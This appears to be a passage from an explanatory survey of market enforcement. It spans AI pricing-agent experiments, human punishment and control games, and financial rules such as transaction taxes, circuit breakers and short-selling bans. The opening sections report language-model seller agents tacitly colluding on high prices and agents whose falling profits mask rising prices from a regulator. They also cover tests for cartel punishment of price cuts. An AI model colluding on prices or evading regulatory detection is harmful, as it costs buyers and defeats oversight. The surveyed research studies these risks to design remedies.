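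A warning that the market was monitored lowered the average to 1.58. A system of damages lowered it to 1.51 by deducting from each seller's profits a penalty that grew with the seller's past overcharging and the chance of detection. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. This rule doesn't penalise efficient specialisation, but the regulator has to know the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but hard to establish in a real market.

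The third remedy added a new seller that chose prices at random around the old competitive level. The two original sellers then charged 1.33, below the competitive benchmark of 1.38 for a market with such an entrant. Garra suggests this may be too much competition. But the price is still above the cost of 1, so the extra sales add to surplus, unless running the new seller costs more than those sales are worth or low prices eventually drive firms out. Each combination of rule and instructions had only seven runs, so the exact ranking of the remedies is uncertain.

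The sellers' instructions mattered about as much as the rules did. Other sellers, whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, charged 1.40 with no regulation, so damages could have done little for their buyers.

Fines worked less well in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a similar pricing game. Another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and decided the fines. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, well within the margin of error. *Institutional AI* had fixed triggers, escalating fines and clear notices, any of which might explain its larger effect, although the two markets also differ.

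### Low profits and high prices

Telling the small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion lowered profit by 11%, the same percentage as the move to competition in the duopoly example. But here the price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 and sales fell by 20%. Both buyers and sellers were worse off. The model had become worse at setting prices, but a regulator who looked only at profits would have thought the instruction was working. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions more successfully.

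*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found an even larger discrepancy in markets with four sellers. Each seller ran on its provider's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as possible. The profit index below is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Total surplus is the sum of the consumer surplus and profit that Lee reports.

| Four sellers running on | Average price | Profit index | Total surplus |
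|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.55 |

The GPT market had the lowest profits and by far the lowest surplus, less than half of what a monopoly would have produced. Its sellers let prices rise so high that many buyers left. A rule triggered by high profits would penalize the Claude sellers but not the GPT sellers, even though bringing the GPT market to the competitive benchmark would add more than five times as much surplus as doing the same for the Claude market.

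### The same prices for different reasons

Even together, prices and profits don't show why a market is expensive. In a cartel, a seller keeps its price high because its rivals would punish a cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this threat by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how the other seller behaved in the copy and in the original.

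One small language model was trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that often undercut it. Each model was then paired with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, when a seller cut its price by 10%, its rival did not respond and the seller made more money. In the second, the rival matched the full cut and the seller lost money. The second result was fragile, since only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced high prices in this way.

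*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that the welfare harm comes from high prices, whatever reasoning produces them. On that view, a rule triggered by prices is useful because it can detect the harm without proof of intent. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* warns that some markets have high prices for structural reasons, so such a rule can also penalise lawful conduct. The paper recommends testing agents' behaviour before allowing them to make market decisions.

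The cause also affects which remedy is likely to work. If no one punishes price cuts, a seller that tries lower prices will find that it earns more. A low-priced newcomer could pull the whole market down if sellers match each other's cuts, but sellers that ignore their rivals might keep their prices and lose customers. Some agents misunderstand the market. Before training, Tran and Yu's model set prices far above the monopoly level and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. An agent that already gives up that much money may not respond to a fine, and its owner would do better to retrain or replace it.

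## Laboratory experiments with people: punishment, control and total gains

Economists have tested enforcement on people for decades, in small games played for real money. In most of these games no outsiders can be harmed, so the players' total earnings, minus the cost of punishing, equal net welfare. Experimenters can therefore check whether the extra cooperation is worth the cost of enforcement.

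### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. In the best-known version, four players get 20 tokens each, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor loses 0.6 on each token, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. But the group as a whole gains 0.6 on each token, so each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

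In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the working-paper version of a 2000 article, Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play this game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with the option to punish. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30. Both the target's lost earnings and the punisher's payment were losses to the group, like the sanctions in Ng and Shen's barter market.

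| Groups | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others, even in the last round, when they had nothing to gain from it. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as it ended.

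Earnings took longer to improve. In the first round they were about 40% lower with punishment than without. Earnings with punishment became higher in round 4 for fixed groups, but only in round 9 for changing groups. By the last round they were roughly 20% higher in fixed groups and 10% higher in changing ones. The rise in contributions alone would have increased the fixed groups' last-round earnings by about 41%, so punishment was still cancelling around half of the gain.

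### Ten rounds or fifty

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) found no gain in earnings from allowing punishment. They paired 104 people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 75% chance after each round of playing another with the same partner. A player who cooperated paid 1 to give the partner 2, or 3 in a second version. A player who defected took 1 from the partner. In some sessions, a player could instead punish, paying 1 to make the partner lose 4.

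Cooperating adds 1 to the pair's total in the first version and 2 in the second, defecting adds nothing, and punishing destroys 5. The average gain per player in each round therefore follows from how often people chose each move:

| Partner's benefit from cooperation | Punishment possible | Cooperation | Punishment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
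| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

In the first version, cooperation more than doubled, but a punishment rate below 8% was enough to cancel the benefit. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoffs in either version, and the people who earned the most punished the least. This gives individuals a reason not to punish, but it doesn't show whether punishment is good for the group, because a punisher may pay to discipline someone whose later partners benefit.

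Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected that such experiments were too short. Their 2008 study put 207 people into fixed groups of three and told them whether they would play 10 rounds or 50. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham press release, explains that each token put into the project paid 0.5 to every member, and that a player could give up 1 to take 3 from another player. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, reports the effects of allowing punishment. Since each extra token contributed adds 0.5 to the group's total, these effects also imply how much the punishing cost.

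| Effect of punishment, per player and round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens contributed | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Value of the extra contributions | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Implied loss from punishing | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |

A longer game helps partly because the losses from early punishment are spread over more rounds. Once players expect punishment, they contribute, and the threat costs nothing unless someone has to carry it out. But people who knew they had 50 rounds to play also contributed more and punished less in their first ten rounds than people who had only ten. The benefit collapsed in the fiftieth round, when earnings fell sharply. A ten-round trial would have led an operator to reject a rule that raises earnings over fifty rounds, and the trial's early rounds would have been a poor guide to the early rounds of a permanent rule.

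The long-run gain also depends on punished players being unable to retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, had 120 students play 30 rounds in groups of four. When players had one chance per round to punish anonymously, average earnings in the second half were 27.7, against 22.7 without punishment. In another version, players could see who had punished them and retaliate, for as many stages as they could afford. Contributions were about as high, but some groups feuded and earnings reached only 24.3, not significantly different from earnings without punishment. However, with ten groups per version, earnings under the two kinds of punishment didn't differ significantly from each other either.

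Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) raise another doubt about long horizons. In most experiments players get a fresh 20 tokens each round, so being punished in one round doesn't leave them with less to contribute in the next. But if punishment leaves a hunter too weak to hunt the next day, the loss carries forward and the whole group eats less. A trader who loses working capital to fines is in a similar position.

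### Punishing people who cooperate

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. In some cities, such as Boston, students punished almost only those who had given less than the punisher. In others, such as Muscat and Athens, they also punished those who had given as much as the punisher or more, and about as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this second kind antisocial punishment.

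Across the 16 cities, antisocial punishment was strongly correlated with lower average contributions (r = −0.90), and punishment produced an at least weakly significant increase in contributions in only 11 of them. The last column below shows how many points each player could have assigned per round before the losses from punishment equalled the gains from the extra contributions.

| City | Contribution, no punishment | Contribution, punishment | Value of the change | Break-even points |
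|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 | none |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 | none |

In Muscat and Athens, punishment was a dominated policy because groups cooperated less and earned less with it than without it, even before subtracting the cost of punishment points.

Revenge explains part of this. People who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next, although they didn't know who had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. Even so, the cities may differ largely in their mix of people. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) reanalysed the data and sorted players into two types, the 64.7% who punished only free riders and the 35.3%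 who also punished contributors. The second type was more common where antisocial punishment was high.

Herrmann and colleagues see this as a reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state. If a platform does the punishing itself, traders cannot use punishment to take revenge on each other, but the platform can still punish an honest trader by mistake.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested such mistakes with 339 students in Sydney. They played in groups of three for 50 rounds, and in each round each player could contribute all 20 of their tokens or none. In half of the sessions, the public record wrongly showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10% of the time. Regular punishment took 3 tokens from the target for each token spent, up to the target's total earnings for that round, including any tokens kept. Strong punishment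 took 6, with no such limit.

| Public record | Punishment | Average contribution | Points assigned | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| Correct | Regular | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Correct | Strong | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| 10% wrong | None | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
| 10% wrong | Regular | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
| 10% wrong | Strong | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

Players earned more under harsher punishment when the records were correct. When some records were wrong, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but lowered earnings, because players assigned more than twice as many punishment points as they did with correct records. People who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Strong punishment brought earnings back to slightly above their level without punishment.

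The evidence for the dip in the middle is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes the fall from 22.0 to 19.1 as significant, but a direct comparison of the groups gives a *p*-value of 0.32, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The advantage of strong over regular punishment is better supported (*p* = 0.033). However, unlike traders in a real market, players couldn't leave the game, which favoured strong punishment because the upper limit on fines, at which honest traders leave, never applied.

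### One game in 360 versions

The experiments so far differ in group size, length, payoffs and many other features, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 such features at once, in 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people recruited online. Each version with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical version without it.

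Earnings are measured on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. On average, punishment reduced earnings by more than the extra contributions raised them. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the players' tokens and lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

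The estimated effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around the average. In the second wave, which tested 20 pairs of versions 8 to 12 times each, it ranged from −44% to +29%. These are the extremes of 20 noisy estimates, so they overstate the true range, just as the best of many simulated policies looks better than it is. By the study's measure, only a little over a third of the variation between pairs reflected real differences.

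Whether players could chat mattered most. A statistical model trained on the first wave predicted earnings with punishment in the second. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the information about chat, the model's error grew by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. This doesn't fit easily with the gains over 50 and 30 rounds described above, which groups achieved without discussion. Game length may matter in some settings without chat and not in others.

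The damage a punisher could do per token spent barely affected the predictions, which also seems to conflict with the results from Sydney. But that damage was at most 4 tokens in the online games, while strong punishment in Sydney removed 6 and had no cap.

People were bad at predicting these results. The model explained 53% of the variation in the new results, while the average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%. None of the 553 people who made forecasts, experts or not, predicted the results better than the model. An operator's hunch about whether punishment will help in its own market therefore deserves little trust without a trial.

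### Control that displaces goodwill

Enforcement can also lower total gains by making people less willing to do more than the rules require. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a two-player game between an agent and a principal. The agent has 120 units and can transfer some to the principal, who receives double that amount. Total earnings are therefore 120 plus whatever the agent transfers. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum transfer, for example 10 units.

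Falk and Kosfeld report in *Distrust* (2004) that most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, even though a minimum should help with a selfish agent, who gives nothing unless forced. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since they chose not to restrict the agent.

The effect of a minimum on the principal's payoff depended on how high it was. Suppose 40% of agents are selfish and give only the minimum, while 60% are generous and give 30 when there is no minimum but 20 when there is a minimum of 20 or less. A minimum of 10 raises each selfish agent's transfer by 10 and lowers each generous agent's by 10, so the average transfer falls by 2. A minimum of 20 raises each selfish agent's transfer by 20 and lowers each generous agent's by the same 10, so the average rises by 2. In this example,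 the principal does worse with weak control than with no control or strict control.

Later experiments found the same reaction but a smaller effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and called the result an unsuccessful replication, although they too observed hidden costs. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025; first published in 2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, report four repetitions, in which the hidden costs were mostly small. In an extension with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they did in the game, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. People may be more willing to show resentment when it doesn't reduce their pay. The entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* in FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed.

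A weakly enforced rule did similar damage in the field. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, had villagers in rural Colombia decide how much time to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest, where collecting it harmed the local water supply. Some groups faced an official limit with a small chance of inspection. Their choices became more self-interested as the rounds went on, although standard theory predicted that the limit would raise earnings. Groups that could simply talk the problem over did better. Talking helped here without any formal penalty, whereas in the online games it helped punishment to work.

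In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups about doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine.

The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting and now felt that they were paying for a service. Another is that parents learned from the small fine how little would happen if they were late. Either could explain why lateness stayed high. The study doesn't show that a larger fine would have failed, or that total gains fell. The fine was a transfer, and the centres recorded late arrivals, not how much parents and staff valued the extra time. If parents valued it more than the staff did, surplus rose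 even though compliance got worse.

### The same kind of games with a language model

People in these experiments respond to anger, guilt and distrust as well as to money. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) describes tests for similar motives in GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The model played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, over 50 sessions of 18 scenarios. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Rejecting an unfair offer therefore punishes the proposer, but it costs the responder their own share.

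Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight the model's choices gave to each motive and compared the results with human estimates. The weight on avoiding having less than the other player was close to the human level (0.18 against 0.16), while the weight on avoiding having more was nearly three times as high (0.67 against 0.24). But the model's choices barely changed when the payoffs did, and they were poorly matched to its predictions of what the other player would do. Instructions to act selfishly made little difference to this. Such an agent may cooperate without any threat of punishment, but it may also fail to respond when an operator doubles a fine.

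After the model was trained on a few hundred examples generated from a formula for pure self-interest, its choices matched its expectations much better. The tests did not include peer punishment or a minimum requirement, so they can't show whether a language model would take revenge on a contributor or do less for a principal who distrusts it.

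## Financial markets: transaction taxes, trading halts and bans

In real stock and bond markets, governments have tried several of the controls used in the SWARM experiments. They have taxed trades, halted whole markets and banned one kind of sale. They often reversed these rules within a few years, and once within days, so researchers can compare the same market with and without them.

These rules mostly target volatility, meaning large price swings, and the crashes that can spread from a market to banks and employers. Surplus is harder to measure here than in a market for goods. If a retired teacher sells shares to pay for a new roof and the buyer is saving for old age, both gain, but if two speculators disagree about tomorrow's price, one will win what the other loses. So a fall in trading volume alone doesn't show how much surplus a rule has destroyed.

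### Sweden's transaction tax

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing the buyer and the seller 0.5% each on share trades, and in July 1986 it doubled both rates. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, explain that the government mainly wanted revenue, and that trade unions resented the high pay in an industry they considered unproductive. The government also argued, less prominently, that the tax would steady prices by making short-term speculation less profitable.

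The tax fell on the services of Swedish brokers, so traders could avoid it by using a broker in another country. In *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, Campbell and Froot (1994) followed a group of large American institutions that paid an average of 1.36% in tax to buy and later sell Swedish shares in 1987. By 1990 they paid 0.26%, although the official rate was still 2%, and they traded Swedish shares about as much as before. Swedish investors found it harder to trade abroad and more often stopped trading. London handled about half of the trading in Swedish shares by 1990, according to Umlauf (1993), *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market*, as summarized by Swan and Westerholm in *The Impact of Transaction Costs on Turnover and Asset Prices*.

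In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and similar securities. The rate on long-term bonds was only 0.03% at most for buyer and seller together, but in the first week bond trading was about 85% below its average in the summer of 1987, before the government proposed the tax. Trading in bond and bill futures was down by about 98%. Traders could avoid the tax without going abroad, because untaxed securities with almost the same payoffs were available in Sweden. The finance ministry had expected 1,500 million kronor a year from this part of the tax and received about 50 million. *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* (Burman, Gale and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Swedish tax as a whole raised 5% of its forecast in 1989, but that figure matches the bond tax alone, which raised 80 million kronor that year.

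To find out whether the tax calmed prices, Barr and Sellin modelled the variance of share returns, *h*, as

*h*ₜ = *ω* + *αu*²ₜ₋₁ + *βh*ₜ₋₁ + *θτ*ₜ,

where *u* is the unexpected part of the previous return and *τ* is the tax rate. The terms in *α* and *β* allow for the way turbulent days follow one another. If the tax calms the market, *θ* is negative. (Their full model has a separate term for the tax on dealers.) With daily data and the usual bell curve for returns, *θ* came out positive and statistically significant, as if the tax had increased volatility. But extreme returns are much more common than a bell curve allows. When Barr and Sellin used a distribution with more extreme values, the estimate shrank to 0.0011 with a standard error of 0.0074, which could easily be chance. They found no reliable effect on the volatility of treasury bills either.

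This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but other evidence doesn't favour the tax. Swan and Westerholm found that volatility fell when Sweden and Finland removed their taxes. They measured volatility as the gap between a share's highest and lowest price of the day, which may narrow simply because trading costs fall. They also cite Lindgren's *Transaction Taxes and Stock Market Volatility*, which compared 14 stock markets and found that taxes above 0.5% increased volatility and lower ones had no significant effect.

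Sweden abolished the bond tax in April 1990 and the last of the share tax in December 1991. Over the following year or so, the annual value of share trading rose from 22% to 30% of the market's value. As a way to steady prices, the tax was a dominated policy, since the market was at least as stable without it and had more trade. The tax did work as a way to shrink the financial industry, though partly by moving business to London.

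Britain's stamp duty shows how much a tax's design affects how easily investors can avoid it. It taxes the transfer of legal ownership of British shares at 0.5%, wherever the buyer and seller live, so investors can't avoid it by using a foreign broker. It raised £830 million in 1992–93. Investors can still avoid it by trading derivatives, contracts whose value follows the share price.

### France's tax and its comparison groups

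In August 2012 France introduced a tax of 0.2% on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion. Like the British duty, it depends on where the company is based, not where the trade takes place.

Because the tax covered only some companies, researchers could compare the change in taxed shares with the change in similar untaxed shares over the same period (a difference-in-difference method). *Assessing the Financial Transaction Tax in France* shows why this comparison is necessary. The number of trades in taxed shares fell by 27% within 40 days, but by only 16% after adjusting for the German market, so the rest of the fall would probably have happened without the tax.

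Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2014), in *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity*, compared the taxed shares with those of smaller French companies and foreign companies on the same exchange. They found less trading but no significant change in how far a trade moved the price, which is one measure of liquidity (the ease of trading quickly at a fair price). Volatility fell in the taxed shares in the second half of 2012, but according to the Paris School of Economics' summary of the study, it fell by a similar proportion in the untaxed ones.

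Other evaluations disagree on both points:

- Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta, in *The impact of the French Tobin tax*, found that volatility within the day fell. They also found that trading declined about as much in small companies that didn't pay the tax, which casts doubt on how much of the decline the tax caused.
- Colliard and Hoffmann, in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that lower trading volume reduced liquidity. Long-term investors came to hold more of the shares, as supporters of such taxes hope, but the market did not work better as a result.
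- Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022), in *The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets*, found that traders had responded before the tax took effect. After allowing for such short-run effects, they found only weak evidence of a lasting fall in trading, and weak evidence of a lasting fall in volatility.

The timing may explain part of the disagreement. If investors bring purchases forward to July to escape a tax that starts in August, trading is unusually high in July and unusually low in August, so a comparison over 40 days exaggerates the permanent effect. Eichfelder and colleagues cite Colliard and Hoffmann's finding that trading recovered in the most heavily traded shares but stayed 20% lower in less liquid ones.

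### Revenue and real loss

Markets Media's *FTT falters as buy side moves liquidity from affected markets* reports that the French tax raised €200 million in its first three months, against an expected €530 million. Neither the shortfall nor the revenue, which is a transfer, measures the loss to society.

A rough estimate of the real loss is possible. A trader who avoids a tax of *t*, whether by not trading or by using a substitute, must lose less than *t* by doing so, or they would have paid. If these losses are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, they average *t*/2. If a share *q* of trades escapes the tax, the real loss for each unit of revenue is therefore

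*q* / (2(1 − *q*)).

| Tax | Share of trades that stopped or moved | Real loss per unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| France, typical lower estimate | 10% | 0.06 |
| France, less liquid shares | 20% | 0.13 |
| Sweden, bonds | 85% | 2.8 |

On these figures, France lost 6 to 13 cents of surplus for each euro it collected, while Sweden's bond tax lost almost three kronor for each krona. With revenue of 50 million kronor, the Swedish loss would be about 140 million a year. The true losses could be higher, because the formula leaves out the cost of a thinner market to those who still trade in it, or lower, because it counts speculators' bets as worth as much to society as the teacher's sale. Burman and colleagues conclude from the research that such taxes clearly reduce trading, but that how much of the lost trading was unproductive remains unknown.

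They also estimate that an American tax would raise the most money, about $75 billion a year, at a rate of 0.34%. A higher rate would collect less and discourage more trades, so only a reduction in harm could justify it. For bubbles, even that justification is doubtful. In *Can a Financial Transaction Tax Prevent Stock Price Booms?*, Adam, Marcet and colleagues (2015) model a market in which people trade only because their beliefs differ. This assumption should favour a tax, but they still find the tax undesirable.

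### How a rush to sell can bring on a halt

*Critical Market Crashes* gives the case for halting a whole market with a circuit breaker, which is that brokers get time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more money from those who trade on credit. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a falling market, in which people sell because they expect others to sell, to a bank run. A pause might interrupt such a run.

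Investors rushing to sell before an expected trading halt can also trigger it. Suppose trading will stop for the day if a share index falls 7%, and it has already fallen 5%. Investors who want to sell would normally do so gradually, because selling everything at once gets a worse price and costs them 0.5% of the value of their shares. If the halt comes before they sell, they have to wait until the next day, which costs them *L*%, and *L* is highest for people who need the money today. Rushing is worthwhile when the chance of a halt multiplied by *L* exceeds 0.5.

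1. With the index down 5%, the chance of a halt is 10%. Only investors with *L* above 5 sell at once.
2. Their sales push the index down to 6% below its starting level and raise the chance of a halt to 25%. Investors with *L* above 2 now sell too.
3. At 6.5% down, the chance is 50%, and everyone with *L* above 1 joins in.
4. Buyers hold back because they might be unable to resell, so each sale moves the price further, and the index reaches 7%.

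Without the circuit breaker, most of these investors would have had no reason to hurry. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in an early model that halts can increase price swings by making people trade sooner than they should. In a version with two markets that halt together, traders and volatility both move from the main market to the smaller one.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model the whole path of prices and find a "magnet effect": as the index approaches the limit that triggers a halt, volatility and trading rise sharply, which makes a halt more likely. The effect does not depend on panic. Investors in the 2017 version of the model trade to share risk, and the circuit breaker still lowers share prices and increases volatility.

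The same problem can also arise in markets where people bet on real-world events. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) warns that a halt at a known time can concentrate trading just before it. A halt may also reduce forced sales in the final hour simply because nobody can trade, so the drop isn't evidence that the risk of manipulation has fallen.

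### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The index reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, this time within half an hour of the opening. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed.

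American exchanges also halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but these halts have a much better reputation. Each began when the S&P 500 had fallen 7% and lasted 15 minutes, and the index did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of the four days. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes a finance professor who says that most Americans regard circuit breakers as necessary in a chaotic market.

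The different limits could explain much of the contrast. After the first pause in China, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would trap sellers overnight. In the United States the next limit was 6 points away, and reaching it would have stopped trading for only another 15 minutes. In the example above, *L* would therefore be small and few people would gain by rushing. But the two panics also differed, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen in March 2020 without the halts. The halts may have calmed investors, or the selling may have been about to slow anyway.

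Proving the magnet effect is just as difficult. Heavy selling just before a limit isn't enough evidence, because a market that has fallen 6% is already in trouble. Researchers have to compare that selling with selling on equally bad days when no limit was near. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues report that their data support the model's predictions. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in the crash of 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses, but three countries are too few to show whether the rules contributed.

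In the Chen model, a circuit breaker lowers welfare when people trade mainly to share risk, but can raise it when they mainly speculate on mistaken beliefs.

### Short-selling bans

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. In September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, regulators in many countries banned short selling of bank shares or of all shares. They feared that short sellers would push bank shares below their true value. A bank whose shares collapse may have to sell its assets at low prices, which can damage other banks, so the bans aimed to prevent harm to parties outside the trades.

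Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, compared countries that started and ended their bans on different dates, and some that had none. Their data cover 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. They measured liquidity mainly by the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept, as a percentage of the share price. A "naked" ban forbids short-selling shares without borrowing them first, and a "covered" ban also forbids short-selling borrowed shares.

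| Comparison | Rise in spread, naked ban (percentage points) | Rise in spread, covered ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries with spread data | 1.28 | 1.98 |
| 12 countries that banned short sales only for financial shares | 2.43 | 2.75 |
| The same 12, adjusted for each day's general conditions | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The adjustment removes more than four fifths of the effect, because spreads were rising everywhere during the crisis. The remaining effect is still substantial compared with the 1.24% spread on a typical share in the sample. When Beber and Pagano matched each banned share with a similar exempt one, the effects were about twice as large as in the last row. Spreads narrowed when countries lifted covered bans, and the bans did three to four times as much damage to shares without traded options, which give investors another way to bet on a fall. Both patterns suggest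 that the bans themselves reduced liquidity.

A wider spread is partly a transfer from people who want to trade at once to the dealers who serve them. The market as a whole loses when trades no longer happen and when prices carry less information. Beber and Pagano found that bad news took longer to reach the prices of shares under a short-selling ban.

The bans also failed to support prices. In the United States, shares covered by the ban did better than exempt ones for about three weeks, but the government announced its bank rescue at the same time. In the other countries whose bans covered only financial shares, the bans had no significant effect on prices or were associated with lower ones. Christopher Cox, the head of the American regulator, had said the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets", but by December 2008 he had decided that "on balance the commission would not do it again".

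Where regulators used a milder rule, requiring short sellers to disclose their positions, spreads were about half a percentage point narrower. Disclosure may discourage aggressive selling while still letting people who know the bad news trade.

Comparing banned with exempt shares cannot detect a benefit shared by both groups. If a ban had saved a large bank and so prevented a wider collapse, the exempt companies would have benefited too. The comparison can therefore measure the damage to liquidity much better than the value of a crisis avoided.

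### Bank capital and crises that don't happen

This difficulty is greatest for rules on bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses first. Banks with more capital can survive larger losses. But capital usually costs them more than borrowing does, so they charge more for loans, and some worthwhile investments don't take place.

Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year and has a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year. A regulator can raise the capital requirement in four steps, each of which lowers output by 1 a year. The table shows the harm each step avoids in an average year, under three assumptions about the total cost of a crisis. The figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

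| Step | Yearly chance of a crisis | Crisis costs 200 | Crisis costs 600 | Crisis costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% to 3.0% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 3.0% to 2.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% to 2.3% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.3% to 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

A step is worthwhile if the harm it avoids exceeds 1. If a crisis costs 600, the regulator should take three steps, and a fourth would be over-tightening. If a crisis costs 1,500, because output never fully recovers, all four are worthwhile. If it costs 200, only the first clearly is. The best level of stringency therefore depends heavily on a cost that economists can estimate only from a few past crises.

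After the first step, 97 years in 100 pass without a crisis, so most of the record shows only the cost of the rule, as with rare disasters in a simulation. Waiting for better data is impractical, because researchers would need about 5,300 years of data under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk from 4% to 3%. With 30 countries under each rule, that would take more than 170 years, and longer if crises tend to strike many countries at once.

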